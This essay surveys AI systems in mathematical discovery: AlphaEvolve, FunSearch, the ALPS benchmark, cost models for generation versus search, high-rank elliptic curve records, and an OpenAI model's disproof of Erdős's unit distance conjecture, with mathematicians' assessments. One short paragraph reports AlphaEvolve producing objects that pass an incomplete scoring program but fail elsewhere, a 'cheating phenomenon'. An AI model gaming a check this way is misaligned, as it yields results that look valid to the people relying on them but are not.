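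In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most of them, improved on several and fell short on others.

They mostly used it in "search mode", where the model writes programs that search for an object instead of building it directly. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and is scored on the best object it finds. One slow call to the model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. However, a series of specialised search programs may produce a good object without any explanation of it.

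In "generalizer mode", the model has to write one program that builds a good object of every size. This is harder, but it can lead to a formula. An example is the problem of Kakeya sets. Take all points (x, y, z) whose entries are remainders modulo a prime p. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. If p leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve's construction has

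p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5 it uses 53 of the 125 points to cover all 31 directions. The best earlier result had the same first two terms and an unspecified remainder of at most a constant times p, so the improvement is small.

Two other Google systems completed the work. Deep Think derived the formula and a proof, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand. AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional construction agreed with a published one outside a three-dimensional part of the space. Nobody had given AlphaEvolve the published paper, although the construction might have been in the language model's training data.

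Expert advice greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results on Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points such that every point of the space, whether or not it is in the set, lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. The aim is again to use as few points as possible. In a plane over a number system with q elements, where q is a perfect square, the best known sets leave out about q^1.5 of the q² points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that is about 94,000 points instead of about a million. When the researchers told it that q^1.5 was possible, it found sets that leave out about that many.

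AlphaEvolve's first Nikodym sets in three dimensions used surfaces too complicated for Deep Think to analyse. The researchers replaced them with simpler surfaces, added ideas from probability, and obtained a better construction than either AlphaEvolve's or the previous best. Tao wrote a separate paper on it.

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the person using it was an expert in the problem. This makes it hard to say how much credit the system deserves, because the expert chose the problem, wrote the scoring program and often suggested an approach, while the model wrote the programs that turned the suggestion into a good object.

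Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. The cheapest language model beat the published bound for a few dollars on a problem about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, but it needed about twice as many calls as a stronger model. It also could not find the most elaborate Nikodym sets. Using only the strongest model sometimes gave worse results than mixing in a weaker one, and the researchers suggest this was because the weaker model's ideas were more varied, though worse on average.

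The scoring program often caused problems. If a condition has to hold at every point but the program tests only some of them, AlphaEvolve may produce an object that fails at the others. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon". A correct score can also give too little guidance. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score that counted touching pairs would stay the same until two cylinders met. A score that measured the distances between them worked better because it rewarded small improvements.

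Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had spent the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. Its records may not last long, since other researchers had already improved some of the results that Google DeepMind announced earlier in 2025.

### Objects that are too large to score

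A program can score a graph or a cap set because the object is finite, but an infinite object or family needs a proof. AlphaEvolve's constructions for Kakeya sets were a partial exception, because the system could first score them on a range of primes.

The benchmark ALPS, by Xie and colleagues, tests construction on problems that have no finite solution. Each problem gives an equation about an operation, a rule that combines any two elements of a set into an element of that set. The solver must either construct an infinite set with an operation that satisfies the equation or prove that none exists. One-element sets don't count as solutions because they satisfy every equation. An equation is included only after a program proves that no larger finite set works.

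The proof that no finite set works uses a difference between finite and infinite sets. On a finite set, a rule that never sends two elements to the same place must reach every element. On the whole numbers from 0 upwards, the rule "add 1" never sends two numbers to the same place but never reaches 0.

Local search cannot build an infinite set by adding one element at a time to raise a score. In tests that Xie and colleagues published in August 2026, the strongest reasoning model solved 14% of the proof problems but did not construct any infinite sets. But three months earlier, a general reasoning model had refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture with a construction that works for arbitrarily large sets of points.

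## The argument that a system designed to generate beats search

PatternBoost, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve found objects that earlier searches had missed. One explanation is that generative models have an advantage over older methods simply because they generate. Liang and colleagues make this argument against traditional AI, which relied mainly on search. They give it only a few sentences, and their full reasoning seems to be this:

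1. Engineers design generative AI to produce new items.
2. Mathematical discovery needs many plausible candidates.
3. Patterns learned from data make a model's candidates more plausible than those from hand-written rules.
4. A verifier makes mistakes cheap, because it rejects bad candidates automatically.
5. Therefore generative AI has an advantage over earlier AI methods.

### Testing the premises

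The claim that generative AI generates is close to a tautology, and Liang and colleagues themselves call it "seemingly tautological". Older programs generate too. A short program can print every graph on 20 points, given enough time, and AM produced about 200 new concepts in the 1970s. A more useful claim is that one generative model can produce many kinds of object. The survey notes that a language model can pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt and apply it without further training. A mathematician can therefore ask the same model for graphs and polynomials, whereas an enumeration program needs new code for each. This saves work in setting up a search, but it does not make any single candidate better.

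Some discoveries need many candidates. Wagner's network went through thousands of rounds of graphs before it reached a counterexample. But Gauss needed only one idea to add the numbers from 1 to 100. Generating more candidates helps only if the system can propose the answer, and otherwise someone has to change what it can propose.

The claim about learned patterns matters most, but the word "plausible" in it is ambiguous. It can mean that a candidate resembles existing mathematics or that it is likely to pass the test. Ordinary training on mathematical text rewards resemblance. If experts have missed a counterexample for decades, they have probably tried the objects that resemble textbook examples, so a model that imitates textbooks could do worse than random guessing. But many record-breaking objects have a symmetry or a short description, and a model that writes code tends to favour those,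 as FunSearch did with its symmetric admissible sets.

How easily mistakes can be weeded out depends on the verifier. A program can check a cap set almost instantly, but testing can never confirm a conjecture about infinitely many cases. Even a rare checking error matters when good candidates are rarer still. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts one bad candidate in a million. If one candidate in a billion is good, the verifier will accept about 1,000 bad candidates for each good one, and someone will have to sort through them. If one in a thousand is good, it will accept about one bad candidate for every 1,000 good ones.

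The conclusion also treats generation and search as alternatives, but a generator with a verifier is itself a search, because it tries candidates until one passes a test. Several theorem provers in the survey work this way. GPT-f, for example, samples several possible next steps from a language model at each point in a proof and searches through the branches.

The argument is that a learned proposal distribution may give successful candidates a higher probability than a hand-written rule does. This is an advantage only if the difference is large enough to make up for the extra time and compute that each draw takes.

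### What one success costs

If the draws are independent and each has the same chance of success, then

expected cost of a success = (cost per draw + cost per check) ÷ chance of success per draw

Suppose each draw succeeds with probability p, and let N be the average number of draws needed for a success. The search always makes a first draw, which fails with probability 1 − p and leaves the search where it started. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p.

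In the following invented example, the draws per dollar include the cost of checking.

| Method | Chance of success per draw | Draws per dollar | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search program | 1 in 10⁹ | 10⁷ | $100 |
| Generative model | 1 in 10⁵ | 100 | $1,000 |
| Better generative model | 1 in 10³ | 100 | $10 |

Each draw from the first model is 10,000 times as likely to succeed as a draw from the search program but costs 100,000 times as much, so the model costs ten times as much per success. At this price, a model breaks even with the search program when one draw in 10,000 succeeds.

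Actual prices vary widely. FunSearch's two-million-program experiment produced roughly 1,400 to 2,500 programs per dollar. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports that ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, completed only 25 to 40 rounds of generation per dollar in tests.

When checks are expensive, the method with better candidates has the advantage. If each check in the example cost an extra cent, the search program would cost about $10 million per success, and the first model about $2,000. Fast hand-written search is therefore most competitive where checking is nearly free.

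The formula assumes that the chance of success is known and constant, which is often untrue. Suppose the better model's chance is 1 in 1,000 on half of a set of problems but only 1 in a billion on the rest. Using the model alone would cost about $10 on an easy problem and $10 million on a hard one. It is more sensible to spend up to $50 on the model and then switch to the search program if the model hasn't succeeded. This costs about $80 per problem on average, compared with $100 for the search program alone.

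Random draws can also repeat. If exactly one of a million candidates is good, a program that tries each of them once will find it after about 500,000 attempts on average. Random draws need about a million, and a model that keeps producing the same few answers may need far more. If the model gives the right answer a probability of zero, no number of draws will find it.

Feedback can raise the chance of success as the search goes on. Suppose a record object is five improvements away from a known one, and one draw in 100 makes the next improvement. A system that keeps each improvement needs about 500 draws, while a system that must make all five in a single draw needs about 10 billion. Keeping improvements only helps if the score reflects each one. Ordinary local search can keep its improvements too, so this advantage is not specific to generative models.

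A model can also write the search program instead of proposing the objects, as in AlphaEvolve's search mode. In the example, suppose a model charges $1 to write a program, and each draw costs the same as before but succeeds once in 10⁷ attempts. Running the program until it succeeds costs another $1 on average, so the total is $2, less than either method costs alone.

### Evolving programs with and without a language model

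Researchers were evolving computer programs long before language models could write them. In genetic programming, a computer makes random changes to a collection of programs, swaps pieces between them, scores the results and keeps the best. People supply the building blocks and decide which kinds of changes are allowed. AM similarly made small edits to Lisp programs.

FunSearch keeps the loop of genetic programming but replaces the random edits with edits from a language model. The scoring program and the rule for choosing survivors can stay the same, so comparing the two methods directly tests whether learned proposals are better. Random edits can use only the building blocks they are given, and many of them break the program. A model trained on code can introduce an idea that nobody listed, such as comparing a coordinate with its mirror image, as FunSearch's best cap-set program does. But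 a random edit takes almost no compute, so the model's edits have to succeed much more often to justify the compute they use.

The model in FunSearch also depended on the loop to feed good programs back to it. Gideoni and colleagues asked how much of this search procedure newer models still need. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve work. All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem.

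- **Independent sampling** asks the model for many separate programs and keeps the best one.
- **Sequential sampling** asks for a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran and asks for another batch. It does not favour programs with high scores.

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The table shows four of the nine. AlphaEvolve is not publicly available, so its results come from Google DeepMind's own runs, which probably had much larger budgets and more expert guidance.

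| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Equal spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Smallest triangle formed by a set of points (higher is better) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
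| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |

Most of the differences are small, but all three $20 methods were far behind AlphaEvolve on the spheres. Language models often try to write down the arrangement of spheres directly, and at least in their first answers they do not build on known constructions.

These results suggest that elaborate program selection adds little at this budget. The evidence is limited, since the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and ShinkaEvolve used some cheaper Gemini models while the simple methods used only the strongest. The results also do not show whether a language model beats classical search, because all the methods used language models.

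Changing the problem's formulation made a bigger difference than changing the method. One of the nine problems asks for the best upper bound on a constant in an uncertainty principle, which limits how a function and its frequency spectrum can behave together. With the formulation that AlphaEvolve had used, all the methods lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem themselves so that it was easier to optimise and covered more functions, and all three methods they ran, the simple ones as well as the complicated one, reached 0.3482.

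Hints had a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes expert advice, such as putting larger circles near the centre. With this advice, it reached its developers' own best result in all three runs. With very little advice, it did so in only one of three. Someone comparing two systems with different prompts could easily mistake the expert's knowledge for a better search method.

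*Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026) reports that a more sophisticated method, given 5,000 programs per problem like the same two simple methods, matched or beat their bounds on all nine AlphaEvolve problems tested. It was also likely to be ahead at almost every smaller budget. So the design of the loop can matter, although this comparison too is between ways of using a language model.

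### The race for high-rank elliptic curves

In 2026, people and AI systems competed to find elliptic curves of high rank. A curve's rank is the number of independent solutions, in whole numbers or fractions, needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number of exceptions.

*Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (Costa and Lozano-Robledo, 2026) gives the example of the curve y² = x³ − 2, which has rank 1. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. The line that just touches the curve at this point meets it again at x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, which is another solution. Every other solution comes from repeating this kind of step. A curve of rank 2 needs two starting solutions, because no sequence of steps from one leads to the other. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily high.

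High-rank elliptic curves are hard to find but easy to check. According to Quanta Magazine, almost all elliptic curves have rank 0 or 1. To show that a curve has rank at least 31, it is enough to list 31 independent solutions. A computer checks that each one satisfies the equation, then calculates the regulator, a number that is zero if the solutions are not independent. Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302* lists 31 solutions for one such curve, with a regulator of about 5.5 × 10³⁹. This check proves only that the rank is at least 31, and showing that it is exactly 31 usually depends on unproved conjectures.

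The mathematician Noam Elkies held the record for 18 years with a curve of rank at least 28, found in 2006. Its two largest coefficients have 56 and 83 digits, and there are about 10¹³⁹ pairs of numbers of those lengths, so trying equations at random would be hopeless. As Elkies explains in *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (2026), he instead started from a family of elliptic curves he had found, one for each fraction t, with formulas that give 17 independent solutions on nearly every curve. He then searched for values of t that give extra solutions.

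On 21 April 2006, Elkies found that the curve with t = −2/377 has rank at least 25, beating the previous record of 24. By 1 May, the search had reached t = −9529/5471, whose curve has rank at least 28. Only about 110 million positive and negative fractions have a numerator and denominator no larger than 9,529 in size, and a computer can screen that many. A standard way to do this is to count each curve's solutions modulo many primes, the same counts that revealed the murmurations.

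Elkies's family is a hand-made proposal distribution. It came from deep geometry rather than patterns learned from data, and it greatly raised the chance of success. As far as Elkies knows, every curve of rank above 24 found before the summer of 2026 came from the same underlying surface, including the first curve of rank at least 29, found in August 2024.

In August 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the cryptographer Ava Howell twice broke the record for the rank of an elliptic curve. Their curve of rank at least 30, *curve #273* on the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard, was submitted on 20 August, and one of rank at least 31 followed on 23 August. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that they used an unreleased version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt, though both had extensive knowledge of elliptic curves.

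They did not hold the record for long. On 17 October, theHigherGeometer (2026) reported on the social network Mathstodon that Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken it with a curve of rank at least 32. *Rank ≥ 32*, on the mathematician Andrej Dujella's site of rank records, lists the curve's 32 independent solutions. Costa and Lozano-Robledo date a rank-30 curve by Elkies and Klagsbrun to 2025, so people were also closer behind Claude than the announcements suggested. Elkies describes the Claude curve as the first published curve of rank 30.

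It is unclear how much the AI searches drew on Elkies's method. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* that AI-assisted searches had raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 using a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. But Elkies checked the two curves by Alpöge and Howell and found that neither belongs to the 2006 family. Both can be true if Claude searched a different family in the same general way. Alpöge and Howell had not revealed their method when Elkies wrote on 25 August.

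Nobody can apply the cost formula to this comparison without knowing the method, because the formula requires the number of curves the system tried and the cost of each. Four days is very fast compared with 18 years, but the 18 years do not measure the cost of a hand-designed search. Once Elkies had the right family, the original search went from rank 25 to rank 28 in ten days.

Language models can also help build such a family. Elkies did not publish the equation of the 2006 family until August 2026. Its coefficients have about 800 digits in total, and Elkies had expected reconstructing it from published notes to be a difficult exercise, but was surprised that nobody seems to have managed it for almost two decades. Earlier that month, Michael Rubinstein had sent Elkies an equation, worked out with the help of Claude and xAI's Grok, and shown that the curves of rank 27 and 28 belonged to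 the family.

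## The counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture

Elkies found curves of high rank by choosing a good family of candidates and then searching it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture by choosing a good family of number systems. A proof covers the whole family, so no search was needed. The mathematicians who checked the proof disagree about how original the idea was.

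### Unit distances in a grid

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing has about 2n.

A finer grid can have more pairs of points one unit apart, because these pairs can then lie diagonally, in many directions. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (Emmerich, 2026) gives an example with 23 rows of 23 points, spaced 1/√5 apart. Since 1² + 2² = 5, a move of one step across and two steps up covers one unit. The 529 points have 1,848 unit pairs, compared with 1,012 at unit spacing.

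The number 1105 works much better than 5, because it is a sum of two squares in four different ways:

1105 = 4² + 33² = 9² + 32² = 12² + 31² = 23² + 24²

Each of these gives eight moves, counting order and signs, such as (4, 33), (33, 4) and (−4, 33), for 32 in all. In a grid with spacing 1/√1105, every point far from the edge therefore has 32 neighbours one unit away. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points with this spacing has about 15.3 million pairs one unit apart, compared with about 2 million at unit spacing.

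The 32 ways come from the factorisation 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17. Each of these primes leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, and such primes factorise further in the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i), 17 = (4 + i)(4 − i)

The grid point (a, b) corresponds to the complex number a + bi, and its squared distance from the origin is a² + b² = (a + bi)(a − bi). The number 1105 is 5 · 13 · 17, and these primes factor as (2 + i)(2 − i), (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i) and (4 + i)(4 − i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a point at squared distance 1105. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i)(4 + i) = 9 + 32i, and changing the last factor to 4 − i gives 23 + 24i. There are 2³ = 8 such products, and rotating each by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees gives 32 points.

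Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours but also increases the squared distance, so the grid needs more points for the moves to fit inside it. Including 29, for example, gives 64 neighbours at squared distance 32,045. The best balance gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit pairs, where log is the natural logarithm and the constant c can be as close as one likes to log 2, about 0.69. The term c/log log n is about 0.13 when n = 10¹⁰⁰ and 0.05 when n has a million digits, and it tends to zero as n grows.

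Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that for every fixed ε > 0, the number of unit pairs is at most n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough. The best proven upper bound, of order n^(4/3), is much weaker and dates from 1984.

Mathematicians had good reasons to believe the conjecture. Nobody had improved on the grid in 80 years, although Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, also cites a 2025 theorem by Noga Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann about other ways of measuring distance in the plane. For a typical way of measuring distance, the number of unit pairs is at most about n log₂ n, which is less than the grid achieves with ordinary distance.

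### Fixing the primes and raising the degree

OpenAI (2026) ran a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and the model produced a disproof of the unit distance conjecture. The proof shows that for some fixed δ > 0 there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs at distance 1. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) published a shorter version of the argument and their individual comments.

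The model kept the link between points and numbers but replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems. A number field extends the fractions with solutions of polynomial equations, and its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its elements. The numbers a + bi, where a and b are fractions, form a field of degree 2. Adding √3 gives the numbers a + bi + c√3 + di√3, which form a field of degree 4.

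Tao (2026), in *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, explains the benefit with a rough calculation. In a field of degree D, a prime can break into as many as D factors, which form D/2 mirror-image pairs. Suppose t primes, each of size about T, all break up in this way. Choosing one factor from each pair gives

- about 2^(Dt/2) directions, and so that many neighbours for a typical point
- a set of about n = T^(Dt/2) points

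The number of neighbours is therefore about n^(log 2/log T), whatever the degree. So the gain depends only on the size of the primes.

Erdős's grid has D = 2, so a larger set of points needs more primes. The primes then get larger, and the gain shrinks to zero. The model instead fixed the list of primes and let the degree grow, so T never changed and the gain did not shrink.

Tao's calculation leaves out two difficulties that the proof had to overcome.

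In the Gaussian integers, the factors of a prime are numbers such as 2 + i. In most larger fields they are ideals, which are sets of numbers that multiply as factors do, though no single number plays that role. Ideals fall into finitely many classes, and the ratio of two ideals in the same class corresponds to a number.

The model used the pigeonhole principle. If there are 2^(Dt/2) products of ideals and h classes, some class contains at least 2^(Dt/2)/h of the products. Dividing each of these by one fixed product from the same class gives that many numbers α. Each α divided by its mirror image has length 1, just as (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5 has length 1 because 3² + 4² = 5².

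This works only if h, the number of classes, is much smaller than 2^(Dt/2). h depends on the field's discriminant, a measure of its complexity, which usually grows too fast as the degree D rises. The proof therefore needs infinitely many fields whose root discriminant, the discriminant to the power 1/D, stays below a fixed bound. Then h is at most H^(D/2) for some constant H, so the condition holds for large D if 2ᵗ is greater than H.

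Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to build such an infinite tower of fields, each containing the one before. The symmetries of the tower form a group, described by generators (symmetries that produce all the others) and relations (equations between the generators). If there are d generators and at most d²/4 relations, the group is infinite, so the tower never stops. Forcing a chosen prime to split completely in every field of the tower adds relations, so the proof has to keep the total number of relations within this limit.

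In a small example, Alon and colleagues allow only the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 to divide the discriminants and force 101 to split completely. This leaves 5 generators and at most 6 relations, and since 6 is less than 5²/4 = 6.25, the tower is infinite. They then add i to each field, which raises the root discriminant by at most a fixed factor.

The model's version used more primes. If ℓ primes may divide the discriminants, one can force a number of primes proportional to ℓ² to break up without exceeding the limit, while log H grows only about as fast as ℓ log ℓ. For large enough ℓ, 2ᵗ is therefore far greater than H.

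The Gaussian integers form a grid in the plane, but the whole numbers of a larger field are so dense that even a small disc contains infinitely many. Using more dimensions separates them. The symbol √3 can be read as 1.732 or −1.732, and all the arithmetic still works. A field of degree D that contains i has D/2 such readings, not counting mirror images. Listing a number's value under each reading as complex coordinates turns the whole numbers into a lattice, a regular grid in D dimensions. For example, 1 + √3 becomes (2.732, −0.732).

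The construction takes the lattice points inside a box and keeps only the first coordinate of each, which is a complex number and so a point in the plane. In the tower's fields, a number of length 1 in one reading has length 1 in all of them, so two lattice points that differ by one of the directions are exactly one unit apart in the plane. No two lattice points land on the same point in the plane, because different numbers always have different first coordinates.

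The fixed gain comes from the final count. The box contains at most B^(D/2) points, and they have at least G^(D/2) neighbours on average, where B and G are greater than 1 and don't depend on the degree. The average number of neighbours is therefore at least n^(log G/log B). If B were 1,000 and G were 2, for instance, this would be about n^0.1 at every degree.

### How large the gain is

The shorter proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. The gain is this small because Alon and colleagues chose their parameters for simplicity, so that the number of neighbours only just outgrows the losses. By their formula, doubling the parameter that controls how many powers of each factor the construction uses would raise the gain to about 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

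Within days, Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, raised the exponent to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). He used a smaller count of classes and did not require the chosen primes to split completely, which makes infinite towers easier to obtain. The exponent depends on a list of primes and a few other parameters that anyone can try to improve. Emmerich used an evolutionary algorithm that tested 23,064 candidates in less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer and reached 1.0152. Allowing 67 primes instead of Sawin's shorter list raised this to 1.031.

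The page *Erdős unit distance exponent* records further work on MathOverflow. In late May 2026 Naslund, with help from OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, reached an exponent of 1.03583 by improving several of Sawin's estimates and the list of primes. In July Tao gave this as the best known value, although Emmerich mentions reports from June of an exponent above 1.036.

| Result | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Erdős's grid (1946) | 1, plus a term that shrinks to 0 |
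| Alon and colleagues | 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Sawin | 1.014 |
| Emmerich, with Sawin's primes | 1.0152 |
| Emmerich, with 67 primes | 1.031 |
| Naslund | 1.03583 |
| Most that Sawin's method could give | 1.243 |
| Upper bound for any arrangement (1984) | 1.333 |

The search over parameters was useful and took little compute, but it could begin only once someone had the construction. A system that builds point sets and scores them would probably never have found it, because Erdős's grid would look better for any set that a computer could store. If we compare the main terms of the two formulas, a gain of 0.03583 overtakes the grid only when n has roughly 100 million digits, and Sawin's original gain does so only when n has about 10²¹ digits.

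### What was already in the literature

Most parts of the argument had appeared before, as Alon and colleagues document:

- **The grid as a number system.** Erdős's construction amounts to the new one in the Gaussian integers, and number theorists had already counted numbers of length 1 in other fixed fields.
- **The pigeonhole step.** Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument to study classes of ideals, following a suggestion by Philippe Michel and Kannan Soundararajan. They needed it to produce only one number, while the unit distance proof needs a great many.
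- **The towers.** Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built infinite towers in which infinitely many primes break up completely, which is more than the proof requires.
- **Lattices from towers.** Hendrik Lenstra had used towers to build error-correcting codes, and Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman had used them to pack spheres in many dimensions.

Alon and colleagues identify the growing degree as a novel ingredient. High-dimensional lattices are a natural tool for codes and sphere packings, which are themselves high-dimensional problems. But the unit distance problem is about the plane, where the numbers of a high-degree field look too crowded to be useful. The new idea was to do the counting in many dimensions and then return to the plane.

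The solution is creative by McCarthy's test, since it uses concepts that don't appear in the question. But all of these concepts already existed. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". In Boden's terms, the solution is a new combination of familiar ideas.

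The model's proof was also more complicated than necessary. OpenAI's original paper, *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, uses towers whose symmetry groups have sizes that are powers of 3. Victor Wang, one of the nine mathematicians, suggested powers of 2, which are simpler. After reading the proof, Sawin saw that controlling a single prime was enough, whereas the model had controlled many at once.

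### How the model reached the idea

OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* summarises the model's reasoning in more than 110 pages. It begins with simple constructions and estimates that show why each one fails. One construction takes d unit vectors and uses the sum of each subset as a point. This gives n = 2ᵈ points, each with d neighbours at distance 1, or about ½ n log₂ n unit pairs, far fewer than the grid has. Powers of (3 + 4i)/5 all have length 1, but they give only the Gaussian integers again. Several separate copies of a good arrangement do no better than one large arrangement.

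The model then considers the coordinates of the best possible arrangements. These can always be algebraic numbers, meaning solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, but their degree might be enormous. The summary first describes the high degree as an obstacle, then as a possible source of counterexamples. The next line is "Number fields deserve a closer look." An objection follows immediately, that the loss from the extra dimensions may outweigh the gain from the extra directions. One of the checks near the end is whether the number of ideal classes could grow fast enough to cancel the gain exactly.

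The summary describes the model dropping ideas for stated reasons and returning to an apparent obstacle to make use of it, rather than sampling blindly. But OpenAI rewrote the text, so it is not a full log of what the model tried and cannot show how many ideas the model dropped.

### How original the mathematicians thought it was

Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems and had put this one in a "Top 10" list on 16 April 2026, about a month before the announcement. Bloom was very surprised by the result, but less so on learning that it was a counterexample, and less again on seeing that it was a natural, though far from trivial, generalisation of Erdős's grid. In Bloom's view people had missed it because a good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions at once:

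1. spend a lot of time on the problem
2. try seriously to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had said repeatedly that it was true
3. believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and be willing to spend a long time on them
4. know enough about towers of number fields to see that existing theory could supply the right ones

Bloom attributes the model's success to superhuman patience combined with knowledge of a vast range of techniques.

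Sawin explains why even an expert who tried other number fields would probably have given up. The obvious way to generalise the grid is to fix a field, use all its suitable primes up to some size, and let that size grow. Every field then gives Erdős's bound, because suitable primes are about equally common in all of them. The smaller differences between fields are irregular and favour no field. A mathematician who moved from degree 2 to degree 4 or degree 10 would therefore see no improvement, and would have no reason to try a sequence of fields whose degree keeps growing. The gain appears only if the degree grows while the list of primes stays fixed.

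Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields of bounded degree. Tsimerman also thought of increasing the degree, but found it "very scary" because there are so many choices to make: how large the primes and the ball of points should be, and how completely the primes should split. Such attempts take a long time and often fail. Tsimerman suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can keep working on such difficult problems without getting overwhelmed, and warns against calling a finished proof obvious.

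The number theorist Melanie Matchett Wood is more sceptical. She believes that if experts like the nine had come together a month earlier to look for a counterexample, and had spent as much time on it as they spent studying the model's solution, they would have found one. But she says that without the model's proof nobody would have had a particular reason to assemble such a group. She adds that a single success does not show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof.

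Tsimerman's experience counts somewhat against Wood's claim, since it shows that a strong number theorist could look for this kind of counterexample and miss it. It isn't a fair test, though, because Tsimerman worked on the problem only briefly. Wood's imagined experts also start with a large advantage, because someone has already told them to look for a counterexample and which specialists to invite. Much of the difficulty lay in those two decisions. How much they count towards originality depends on how one measures a hint, which Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, addresses in a proposal.

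Arul Shankar gives the model the most credit for its ideas, and describes two changes of perspective. One was to fix the primes and vary the field, which is familiar in some parts of number theory. The other was to vary the field along a tower of growing degree, which is much less common. Shankar calls the proof very "human" and extremely ingenious, and concludes that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Part of Shankar's evidence is that the model spent most of its reasoning looking for a counterexample to a statement that most experts believed. Shankar reads this as some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots, and a tendency to attempt constructions. If the tendency to attempt constructions was the main cause, the model may have been lucky that the conjecture was false, since the same habit would waste time on a true one.

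Alon calls the solution an outstanding achievement and the construction elegant and clever. He thinks every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, so lack of attention cannot fully explain why it had stayed unsolved.

Daniel Litt, who had checked the proof for OpenAI, calls it the first autonomous AI result that is exciting in itself. Litt compares it to a few earlier cases in which a short, clever argument solved a well-known problem, and suggests that such problems may stay open because specialists believe the wrong answer or because the solution needs a field they don't know. Litt also notes that the best autonomous results have come from running models through whole lists of problems, so they reflect a great increase in attention as well as ability.

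Wang points out that sequences of growing degree had already been decisive in other parts of number theory, especially in problems over finite number systems. Wang also asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna expected an AI company to use their papers for a headline result. The original paper did not properly credit earlier work of this kind, a concern Wood also raises.

### Whether the idea carries over

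Bloom judges an AI proof by whether it teaches mathematicians something new about the problem. For the counterexample, Bloom's answer is a qualified yes, because it shows that number theory is much more relevant to such questions than people suspected. But it introduces no new geometric tools, whereas a proof of the conjecture probably would have.

Other researchers used the idea within a few months. *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (July 2026) gives a different proof that avoids ideal classes, as part of a more general result about grids from fields of high degree. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) uses a lattice from a number field on a different geometric problem, and credits the decisive choice of lattice to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro. Anthropic also published a refutation of Erdős's conjecture, with a weaker bound, in *Integral points on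 norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*. The construction has therefore already been more fruitful than most machine conjectures.

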